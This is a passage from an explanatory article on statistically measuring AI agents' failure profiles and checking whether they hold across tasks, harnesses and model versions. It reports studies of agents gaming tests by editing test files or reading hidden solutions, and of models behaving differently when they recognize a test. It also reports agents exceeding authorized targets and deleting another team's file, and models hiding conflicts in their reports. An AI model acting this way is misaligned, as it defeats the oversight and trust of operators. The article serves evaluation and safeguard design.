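| Rate in 1,000 conversations (95% interval) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1.8% (1.1 to 2.8) | 0.6% (0.3 to 1.3) |
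| Rule misstatement | 0.9% (0.5 to 1.7) | 0.9% (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Unauthorized action | 0.3% (0.1 to 0.9) | 1.5% (0.9 to 2.5) |

A very probably fabricates more than B, even though their intervals for fabrication overlap slightly. To compare the two, the shop should calculate an interval for the difference itself, which is 1.2 percentage points with a range of about 0.2 to 2.2. That range excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the gap is trivial or large.

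Published rates can be less precise than they look. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent.

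Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. Sol's score of 1.1 percent is not a multiple of 0.8, so some scenarios must have several variants and the total must be higher than 125. The uncertainty in each score matters more than the exact number of runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent, Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If that is a 95 percent interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. An operator therefore has little reason to treat Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon as different. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 percent, is clearly worse than both.

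The tracker's definition of cheating also groups together failures that an operator needs to classify separately. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That is an unauthorized action, but rigging a scorer to report success may also count as fabrication. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so an operator can at least pick out the environments closest to its own.

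### When the count is zero

A clean record is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. If the true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Sixty clean runs are compatible with an error rate of 5 percent. To show that a model's rate of unauthorized actions is no higher than model A's 0.3 percent, the shop would need about 1,000 clean runs.

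The rule applies to some of the most impressive published figures. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent of cases. If the test had 60 cases, Astra's true rate could be as high as 5 percent; if it had 1,000, the limit would be 0.3 percent. Both are far below 48 percent, but for an operator that gives the agent 2,000 chances a month to overstep, they would mean up to 100 incidents a month or up to 6.

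Claude Sonnet 4.5's zero in Dar's table is more informative. If about a quarter of the sampled steps were Claude's, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 1 per 1,000 steps, which is below the other models' rates of 3.1 to 5.6.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All of these calculations assume independent runs, and five runs of one task are not independent. If a model misreads the rule about late deliveries, it will probably misread it on most attempts. Statisticians call such data clustered. A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the data are worth:

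effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (a second run is as informative as a new task) to 1 (every run of a task has the same outcome). Suppose the shop's 1,000 runs came from 200 tasks with five runs each, and ρ is 0.5. They provide about as much information as 333 independent runs, and the interval for model B's unauthorized actions widens from 0.9–2.5 percent to 0.6–3.5 percent. If 60 runs of 12 tasks produce no errors and ρ is 1, they count as only 12 observations, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 5 percent to 22 percent.

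The shop can resample its tasks instead of estimating ρ. It draws 200 tasks at random from its 200, allowing repeats and keeping all five runs of each task together, and recalculates the rate. After it repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95 percent of the rates form the interval. This fails when the count is zero, because every resample also gives zero. Dar used the method with commits, the batches in which programmers save code changes. Among the "vulnerable" verdicts that showed how an attacker could reach the flaw, 18 percent were right, with an interval of 15 to 22 percent.

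Adding tasks usually improves the estimate more than repeating them does. A thousand different tasks would give a more precise rate than 200 tasks run five times, but without repeats the shop couldn't distinguish an occasional slip from a consistent misreading. A reasonable compromise is to run most tasks once or twice and repeat the ones that fail, leaving the extra runs out when calculating the rate.

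Clusters can also expose faults in the test. In Dar's data, all four models misjudged 574 of the 2,737 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. One code repository accounted for 265 of the 574, and Dar suspects that some of its labels are wrong. When every model fails the same task, someone should check the label before adding the failure to any model's profile.

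### Borrowing strength from similar models

Suppose the shop wants to try model C, which has had no unauthorized actions in 100 test conversations. The observed rate of 0 percent is too optimistic, and the upper limit of 3 percent is too vague to help. If the shop has tested several similar models in the same harness, it can use partial pooling, which pulls a thinly measured rate towards the average of the group:

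pooled rate = (errors + k × group average) / (runs + k)

The constant k works like a number of imaginary runs at the average rate, and it depends on how much the models really differ. If their true rates vary widely, k is small and each model's own data dominate. If they barely vary, k is large. A common way to set it, which models the spread of true rates with a beta distribution, is

k = average × (1 − average) / variance between models − 1

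If the group averages 0.9 percent, with a standard deviation between models of 0.6 percentage points after removing chance variation, then k is about 250 and the estimates change as follows.

| Unauthorized actions | Observed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 3 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| Model B, 15 in 1,000 | 1.50% | 1.38% |
| Model C, 0 in 100 | 0.00% | 0.64% |

Pooling barely changes the estimates for models A and B, but it moves the estimate for C most of the way to the average. The upper limit for C falls from 3 percent to about 1.5 percent. Pooling also protects the shop from reacting to noise, because when it compares ten models on three classes of error, a few will look unusual by chance.

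If a model's pooled rate is close to the average, the shop has no reason to depart from the common set of safeguards. A new model will start with that set until it has enough runs to justify its own. But pooling can make an outlier look average. The shop can reduce this risk by collecting more runs before it relaxes any safeguard against a serious error, and by pooling only with models that plausibly resemble the new one. Old results from a different harness, or averages over subject areas where the model's profile is unstable, would bias the estimate.

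### Models that recognize a test

None of these corrections helps if a model behaves differently during tests. Suppose model B takes unauthorized actions in 1.5 percent of conversations that it treats as real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 40 percent of the test conversations, the shop will measure a rate of 0.9 percent, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin of error around that wrong rate. The measured rate could also be too high if a model is less careful because it treats the refund as imaginary.

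Models sometimes take the test into account. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that explicitly reason about fooling the grader. The LessWrong post *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* looks for an effect on cheating by comparing how often an older model, Claude Opus 4, cheated when it said in its reasoning that it was being evaluated with how often it cheated when it said it was deployed. This comparison is easy to make with existing logs, but it has two weaknesses. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and a strange or impossible task could cause both the suspicion and the cheating.

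For cleaner evidence, the shop could run an experiment with two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User 4, and one with realistic names, order histories and spelling mistakes. It would assign the versions at random and compare the error rates. A large difference would mean that the model responds to the signs, and even the realistic version may then understate or overstate the true error rate. No difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

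GPT-6.2 Astra shows why an operator should look beyond a good score. It had the lowest rate of cheating on Gray Swan's test, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users about reward hacking and says that "mission creep" is common. He also thinks the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. These are a blogger's impressions, with no count of the total tasks, so they can't overturn a measured rate. The accounts may also differ because people give Astra different work from Gray Swan's scenarios. Still, his warnings suggest what to search for in the logs.

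### What incident logs add

Real use produces errors that nobody thought to test for. In one case Dar reports, agents told to investigate only one designated input repeatedly explored beyond it. Each run still counted as a success, and the pattern became visible only when software grouped similar steps from many runs. In another case, a search tool wrongly returned "no matches found" for valid searches. An operator that looked only at the agent's conclusions might have blamed the model for a fault in the harness.

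Incident reports are a bad source of error rates, however, because they include only the errors someone noticed. An unwarranted refund shows up in the shop's accounts, but a customer who is told a false return deadline may keep the lamp and never report the error. The shop's incident log would therefore overstate how often any model takes unauthorized actions relative to how often it misstates rules.

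A random audit of ordinary conversations can correct for this. Suppose staff report 40 unauthorized actions by model B in a month, and an audit of 1,000 random conversations finds 15. That rate implies about 150 in the month's 10,000 conversations, so staff are reporting roughly a quarter of them. The shop can repeat the calculation for each class of error. Because the audit uses real conversations, it can also be used to check the earlier tests.

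Incidents are most useful as material for new tests. OpenAI's test of authorized targets drew on a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face. Dar's system lets a team turn a past bug into an automatic check, with two precautions that are easy to copy. The team lists runs known to contain the error, and the system rejects any check that doesn't flag all of them. If no run in the new data is relevant to the check, the system records "skip" instead of "pass", because a month without late refund requests, for example, is not evidence that the agent handles them correctly.

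## Checking whether the profile holds across tasks, domains and harnesses

Suppose the furniture shop has measured models A and B on customer-service conversations and now wants its agent to handle emails from suppliers too. To find out whether the old profiles still apply, the shop has to check whether each model's error level stays the same, whether its mix of errors stays the same, and whether the models keep their ranks, so that A still fabricates more than B and B still takes more unauthorized actions.

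If supplier emails are harder and every error rate doubles, the level changes but the mix and the ranks hold, so the shop needs the same safeguards more urgently. But if the new work comes with more powerful tools, unauthorized actions might rise from 3 to 30 per 1,000 conversations for model A and from 15 to 60 for model B. B still ranks worse, but A now takes more unauthorized actions than it makes fabrications (18 per 1,000), so the output check that the shop chose for A no longer addresses its main problem. A shop therefore mostly needs the ranks to hold when it is choosing between models and the mix to hold when it is choosing safeguards.

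### Cheating on different tasks

Much of the evidence concerns cheating, which here means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text-based games and gave each model a simulated file system to explore. In single-player games such as Wordle, the model could open a file containing the solution or take advantage of a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read a leaked file with the opponent's instructions or write its own text into the opponent's input. Software detected each exploit, so the results don't depend on an AI judge. Twelve models played five sequences of three games in each environment, and a sequence counted as cheating if the model used an exploit at least once.

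| Share of sequences with cheating | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

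Of the twelve models, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often and edited the opponent's input most often. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting "does not predict" its behaviour in another. They don't report correlations, but their results are enough to calculate them. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on two exploits, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Five of the six pairs of exploits have correlations between −0.53 and 0.20, none of which is distinguishable from zero with only twelve models. The exception is the correlation between reading the opponent's instructions and editing the opponent's input, which is 0.79. The two files are in the same directory, so a model that looks there will find both. The conclusion therefore seems too strong for exploits this similar.

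It may also be too strong for the others, because some of the rates are very noisy. Each model's rate for bugs comes from 25 sequences. A model that cheated in 10 of them has a 95 percent interval of 23 to 59 percent, which includes the observed rate of every model except Gemini. The order of the other eleven could be mostly chance, in which case it wouldn't correlate with anything.

Ranks were much more consistent across the tasks in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Seven agents built statistical models from three kinds of data, each with a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on fresh data. In the first kind, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. In the second, the test rows had near-duplicates in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips,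 so any score well above 50 percent had to come from fitting the test. Each cell in the table averages two AI judges' verdicts on about 60 runs.

| Share of runs with cheating | Shared users or devices | Near-duplicates | Coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 70% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% | 17% |
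| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 66% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55% | 0% | 8% |

The level fell from 82.5 percent on the first task to 16.3 percent on the last, but the order of the models changed little, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.96. The tasks share their instructions and working routine, which probably helps keep the order stable. Kimi's zero is weak evidence of restraint because 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments.

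Four model versions appear in both studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 9.5 percent of sequences in the games, averaged over the four exploits, but in 69.4 percent of runs in BaitBench. Kimi K2.5 cheated at about the same rate in both, 19.0 percent in the games and 20.8 percent in BaitBench. Sonnet therefore cheated less than Kimi in the games but more than three times as often in BaitBench. The rank correlation between the two studies' cheating rates is 0, although four versions are too few to establish much.

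The two studies also count different things. BaitBench's judges count a submission as cheating if its good score collapses on fresh data, even if the agent reached that score by ordinary optimization. Some of Sonnet's 69.4 percent may therefore be closer to bad statistics than to breaking a rule. The games are better evidence of whether Sonnet will open a forbidden file.

### What models say and what they do

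The simplest way to learn about a model's behaviour would be to ask it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave each of seven models 200 workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut. They then gave the models coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so a correct solution could not pass every test. The instructions said the task would be accepted when all tests passed and prohibited modifying the test file.

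Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas. On the coding tasks, the two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 (86 percent), a difference the dilemmas did not reveal. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure, the rank correlation between stated willingness and actual cheating was 0.30 (p = 0.27). It fell to 0.08 when Ozer and Nti added two more models. Both figures are imprecise, and most of the stated rates were zero, so there was little variation to correlate.

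The study also shows that models with the same cheating rate can differ in how they cheat and what they tell the user. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 each cheated in 83 of 120 attempts. Qwen edited the test file in 18 of them and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 30. Kimi never edited the test file and explained the conflict in 70. A check on the agent's final report would therefore have much more to catch with Qwen.

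These differences disappeared when Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority over the tests and that they should report any conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The original rates describe how the models handled contradictory instructions, and they don't hold even for the same tasks when the instructions are clear.

### Subject areas and split-half reliability

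A profile by subject area would let an operator check a model's answers about law, for example, more closely than its answers about physics. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such profiles in 33 models. The models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from six groups of subjects and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A model's score for a group is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Although the score is not an error rate, it matters to an operator who sends low-confidence answers to a person, because that safeguard works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

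Cacioli used a split-half check to test whether the scores were stable. It randomly divides the questions into two halves, scores the models separately on each half, and correlates the results. The 33 models' overall scores correlated at 0.87 between halves. Cacioli then checked each model's profile by correlating its six subject scores in one half with its six in the other, and the median correlation was only 0.16.

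Half a test is noisier than a whole one. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between halves. It raises the figure for profiles from 0.16 to 0.27. A general version of the formula estimates the reliability of a test k times as long, where R is the reliability of the current one:

reliability of the longer test = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

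The test would need about 11 times as many questions, roughly 16,000, to reach a reliability of 0.8, but the six groups contain only 13,869 in total.

The main problem is a shortage of errors. The median model made 20 errors per subject group, and 28 of the 198 combinations of model and group had fewer than 10. More accurate models leave even fewer errors to study. Some individual differences may be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science, and the two intervals don't overlap. But that was the widest spread among 33 models, and the most extreme result in a large group tends to be less extreme when measured again.

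Patterns that the models shared were more reliable. Confidence was most informative on applied professional subjects, which ranked first in all 500 of Cacioli's resamples of the questions, and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science. An operator could change the common set of safeguards to give less weight to every model's stated confidence on scientific questions.

Low reliability also limits what a comparison between settings can show. The standard formula is

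observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in setting 1 × reliability in setting 2)

If the reliability is 0.27 in both settings, measurements of even two identical profiles would be expected to correlate at only 0.27. An operator who finds that a profile doesn't carry over should therefore ask whether there was a measurable profile at all.

A split-half check can't detect a fault that affects both halves. In the first version of Cacioli's study, GPT-oss-120B seemed to have an unusual profile and a near-chance overall score of 0.53. The software had found no confidence rating in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and had filled in 50 for each. Without those values, the score was 0.80.

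### Different harnesses

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses. One harness let the model use simple tools in a loop. Another added a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and then had it combine the answers. On average, the tool loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

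The averages hide opposite effects on different models. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Over all four benchmarks, Opus led Llama by 18.2 points when the models answered directly and by only 1.8 points under map-reduce.

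Some of the harm from map-reduce arose because it usually dropped the answer options from the parts when it split up a multiple-choice question. Gringras restored the options on a sample of questions about bias and truthfulness, which recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. Question format can also change how models rank under the same harness. On a smaller set of sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus in multiple-choice form (57 percent against 42) and worse in open-ended form (60 against 75). Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, which may explain part of the reversal. An operator who sees Opus's score drop under map-reduce should check what the harness passes to the model before adding a safeguard against sycophancy.

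Harnesses can reverse the order of models on ordinary work too. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four harnesses on matched tasks. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview succeeded 36 percent of the time in the Codex CLI harness, against 31 percent for MiniMax M3. In OpenCode, DeepSeek succeeded 32 percent of the time and MiniMax 63 percent. With so few tasks, DeepSeek's small lead in Codex CLI could be chance, but MiniMax's 32-point gain in OpenCode is hard to attribute to chance. Other measurements were more stable. In all four harnesses, 91 to 94 percent of DeepSeek's runs finished normally with a result that could be scored.

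Zhang and colleagues also found an error that appeared only in some harnesses. On a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 sometimes planned an action in its reasoning but then neither took it nor wrote anything to the user. This happened in 40.5 percent of attempts in the Pi CLI harness, 6.75 percent in Codex CLI, and none in OpenCode or DeepAgents. An operator who tested Kimi only in OpenCode would therefore miss an error that would rank near the top of its profile in Pi CLI.

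Some changes of harness make little difference. When Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their developers' own harnesses to OpenCode, the rate of cheating rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 points for Sonnet. Both changes could be due to chance. *GuardianAgentBench* likewise found that the error mix barely changed across three frameworks. One tentative explanation is that the harness affects a model's tendency to take shortcuts less than its ability to complete the work, though two models are not enough to confirm this.

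### Why a low rate may not carry over

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a general argument for distrusting profiles based on questionnaires, a common kind of safety test that describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. Using the answers to predict an agent's behavior assumes that they generalize across harnesses and across situations. They mainly dispute the assumption about harnesses. An agent receives a long stream of messy information, whereas a questionnaire gives a short description that draws attention to the moral problem. The agent also builds its own sequence of actions instead of choosing from a list, responds to feedback, and relies on the harness for memory and planning. The paper cites studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents.

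GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in the study by Ozer and Nti fits this argument well. But the argument is stronger against carrying over failure rates from a questionnaire to an agent than against carrying over the ranking of models. If every model behaved worse as an agent by a similar amount, a questionnaire would get the rates wrong but still rank the models correctly. The low correlations that Ozer and Nti found are weak evidence against this. The stable ranks in BaitBench don't contradict the argument, because there an agent's behaviour on one task predicted its behaviour on a very similar task in the same harness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard the question as open. For now, a questionnaire can be used to choose what to test, but not to set any of the rates in an agent's failure profile.

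Generalizing across situations is a problem for tests of agents too. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that the same low rate can have different explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown might have little tendency to preserve itself, or it might be reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when the model faces a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. Similarly, model A may issue few wrongful refunds because it applies the returns policy carefully or because it hesitates to move money. In the second case, its good record is weak evidence of whether it will change a supplier's delivery date without permission.

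To separate such explanations, Järviniemi and colleagues set each feature of a situation at random, independently of the others, and then use a regression to estimate the effect of each one. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, varied 12 features, and measured how often the models did something that people would disapprove of. Their statistical model is

log odds of such an action = baseline for this model in this workplace + the effect of each feature

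The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the action. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or 33 percent to about 50 percent. Each pair of model and workplace has its own baseline, so the method doesn't assume that the level for one pair carries over to another. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, telling it to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. An organization that rewrites its instructions on any of these points has good reason to measure again.

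### Deciding how far to apply a profile

An operator can use the following steps before it relies on an old profile in a new setting.

1. List what has changed: the tasks, the subjects, the instructions, the tools and the harness. Look at the exact text that reaches the model, since a harness may drop part of the task.

2. Do a split-half check on the existing data. Divide the tasks at random, keep repeated runs of the same task together, and calculate the error rates in each half. Repeat this with several hundred different splits. With many models, correlate the halves. With two, count how often the same model does worse in both halves.

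3. Run a pilot in the new setting with each model. If the harness has changed, rerun some of the old tasks in the new harness as well, so that the effect of the harness can be separated from the effect of the new tasks.

4. Compare the level, mix and ranks with the old ones, and carry over only what has held.

The shop can do the split-half check with its 1,000 test conversations per model, assuming that each is a different task. Model A fabricated in 18 conversations and model B in 6, and A would do worse in both halves in about 98 percent of splits. B had 15 unauthorized actions to A's 3, and would do worse in both halves in more than 99 percent of splits. The mix of errors within a model is a little less certain. A's 18 fabrications would outnumber its 9 misstated rules in both halves in about 88 percent of splits. The two models had 9 misstated rules each, so neither would be consistently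 worse on that error. Because both halves come from the same setting, these figures show only that the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

For a change of harness, the relevant number is the difference between the two models' changes, which is −16.8 − 18.8 = −35.6 points in Gringras's sycophancy results. Small pilots will detect only very large effects. Prasad and colleagues had about 100 matched pairs of runs per model, and their intervals extended about 8 points in each direction. That is precise enough for cheating rates above 50 percent but far too imprecise for errors that occur in 1 percent of conversations. As in its original tests, the shop can oversample risky requests and weight the results afterwards.

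| Result of the pilot | What the shop can carry over |
|---|---|
| Level, mix and ranks are all similar | The profile and the safeguards based on it |
| The level has changed but the mix has held | The choice of safeguards, after recalculating their costs and benefits |
| The mix has changed but the ranks have held | The comparison between models, but not the choice of safeguards |
| The mix and the ranks have both changed | Nothing, so the shop needs a new profile |
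| There are too few errors to tell | Nothing yet, so the common set stays in place |

The shop can rely on an old profile more readily when adding a safeguard than when removing one. If the profile no longer applies, an unnecessary safeguard wastes some time and money, but a missing one could let the agent cancel a supplier's order.

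## Checking whether the profile survives a new version

A failure profile can become outdated even if a shop keeps the same tasks, instructions and harness, because developers keep replacing their models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. At that pace, a shop that takes a month to measure a profile has only about a month to use it before the next release. Whether it can reuse the old profile after that depends on how much successive versions differ.

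### Cheating in 44 versions

The most direct evidence comes from *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), which gave the same tasks to 44 model versions from six families. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the new data. They use "family" broadly, counting Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as one.

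In the coding tasks, as in Ozer and Nti's, one of five tests contradicts the written specification. One specification is for a function that recognizes palindromes, ignoring spaces and punctuation, but the fifth test expects "no" for "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An honest agent has to leave the fifth test failing and should tell the user why.

Each version attempted 20 such tasks under three conditions: with no pressure, after being told that its last three attempts had failed, and under a threat of shutdown. That makes 60 episodes per version and 2,640 in all. Ozer and colleagues reused 420 of these from the earlier experiment, leaving out the runs in which the model was told that its work would be reviewed.

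Software labeled each episode as cheating or not, without an AI judge. An episode counted as cheating if the agent changed the test file, or if its final code passed the contradictory test after the software had restored the original test file. One researcher reviewed 100 solutions without seeing the model version or the software's label, and agreed with the software on 97 (a kappa of 0.94).

The agents cheated in 1,700 episodes (64.4 percent). They changed the test file in only 8 of these, and in the rest they wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required. Pressure made little difference. Inability doesn't explain the cheating either, since the code passed all four valid tests in 99.1 percent of the cheating episodes.

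| Family | Share of episodes with cheating, by version in order of release |
|---|---|
| Claude | 77%, 52%, 55%, 73%, 70%, 80%, 2%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GPT | 85%, 100%, 100%, 87%, 100%, 97%, 57%, 0% |
| Gemini | 58%, 95%, 90%, 100%, 100%, 87%, 67%, 13% |
| Qwen | 43%, 40%, 47%, 68%, 17% |
| DeepSeek | 32%, 95%, 67%, 88%, 67%, 60%, 43% |
| Kimi | 90%, 87%, 78%, 83%, 95%, 90% |

Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80 percent of episodes, and the next Claude version, Opus 5, cheated in 1.7 percent (one of 60). Those two models differ in size as well as age, but cheating also fell between models of the same size. Opus's rate fell from 70 percent in version 4.8 to 1.7 percent in version 5, and Sonnet's fell from 80 percent in version 5 to zero in version 5.5. Kimi's rate stayed between 78 and 95 percent through all six of its versions.

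### How well one version predicts the next

About 12 percent of the variation in cheating lay between families, 30 percent between versions of the same family, and the rest between episodes of the same version. Knowing the family therefore helps predict cheating much less than knowing the version. When Ozer and colleagues predicted single episodes from other episodes of the same version, their squared error was 42 percent lower than if they had used the overall rate. When they predicted a version from the other members of its family, the error was only 6 percent lower.

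They also tested a forecast an operator might make, that the new version would cheat as often as its predecessor. For the 38 versions with a predecessor in the sample, this forecast was off by 18.3 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the family's other versions was off by 24.4 points, and predicting the overall average was off by 27.9. The predecessor's advantage over the family average could be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.3 to 12.4 points).

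Half of the 38 updates changed the rate by less than 12 points, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error with 60 episodes per version. Seven updates changed it by more than 35 points and account for over half of the total error. An operator who assumes that an update changed nothing will usually be roughly right, but will occasionally be wrong by enough to make its safeguards pointless or inadequate.

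Trends were no safer as a guide. Among versions released before July 2026, later ones cheated more, with the odds rising nearly threefold per year. The average rate was 74 percent for versions from the first half of 2026 and 45 percent for those released from July onward. Anyone extrapolating in June would have expected the next release to be worse. (The researchers chose July as the dividing line after seeing the data, so the break needs confirming with later releases.)

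A model's cheating rate can stay about the same across versions while other behavior that matters for safeguards changes. Kimi K3 cheated in 95 percent of episodes and its successor, K3.1 Pro, in 90 percent. But the final report to the user mentioned the contradiction in 67 percent of K3's episodes and only 17 percent of K3.1 Pro's. Both figures are probably too low because the software searched for keywords and missed some disclosures, but the gap seems too large for those misses to explain. A supervisor who relied on K3's reports to find doctored code would find much less of it after the update.

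The study measured one kind of error on one kind of task. It can't show whether fabrication or rule misstatement changes as abruptly, or whether those errors change together with cheating, so it provides little evidence about the error mix. A new version could stop gaming tests but still misquote the returns policy. Clear instructions eliminated the cheating in Ozer and Nti's study, so some of the differences between versions may come from how they resolve contradictory instructions. Newer models may also be better at recognizing a test. The study does establish that a developer can release two consecutive versions that behave in almost opposite ways on the same task, in the same harness.

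### Other kinds of error

Updates can affect a model's judgement, as in AI essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model.

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
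| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. If a school had switched to the harsher version, its students would have seemed to get worse by 133 points even though their writing hadn't changed.

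If an operator uses an AI judge to label errors and the judge's version changes between two measurements, the agent's failure profile will seem to change too. The operator can keep the judge fixed, or have both versions label the same old runs and correct for the difference. Sunkavalli found that 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove the spurious 133-point drop on average, although a single correction could still be off by about 13 points.

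Evidence on factual errors is more mixed. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for questions a model gets wrong and groups the failures into clusters that share a pattern. Across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-5.2 (2025), the number of clusters fell from 16 to 10, 6 and then 5. Across four Mistral models, it went from 16 to 20, 19 and back to 16, although their error rate on the generated questions fell from 81 to 57 percent.

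The OpenAI result suggests that newer models lose whole categories of failure, but it rests on cluster counts, which are a weak basis for retiring safeguards. The counts rise with the number of errors (the correlation was 0.86 across 12 models), so a falling count may mostly reflect fewer errors. They also depend on which model writes the questions. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 write them in separate runs, GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters instead of 5. Some of the remaining clusters were obscure. One concerned a fine point of spectroscopy, which a test set built from an older model's errors would probably not include.

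Related models seem to fabricate on many of the same questions. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) gave 17 models 827 Arabic questions, mostly chosen because they tend to elicit false answers, and had people label the responses. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of questions on which both fabricated, divided by the number on which at least one did. The table compares their results with the overlap expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, calculated from each model's fabrication rate.

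| Pair | Observed overlap | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of Qwen3 | 69.8% | 43% |
| Grok 4 with and without extended reasoning | 66.8% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 65.8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus and Sonnet | 61.6% | 21% |

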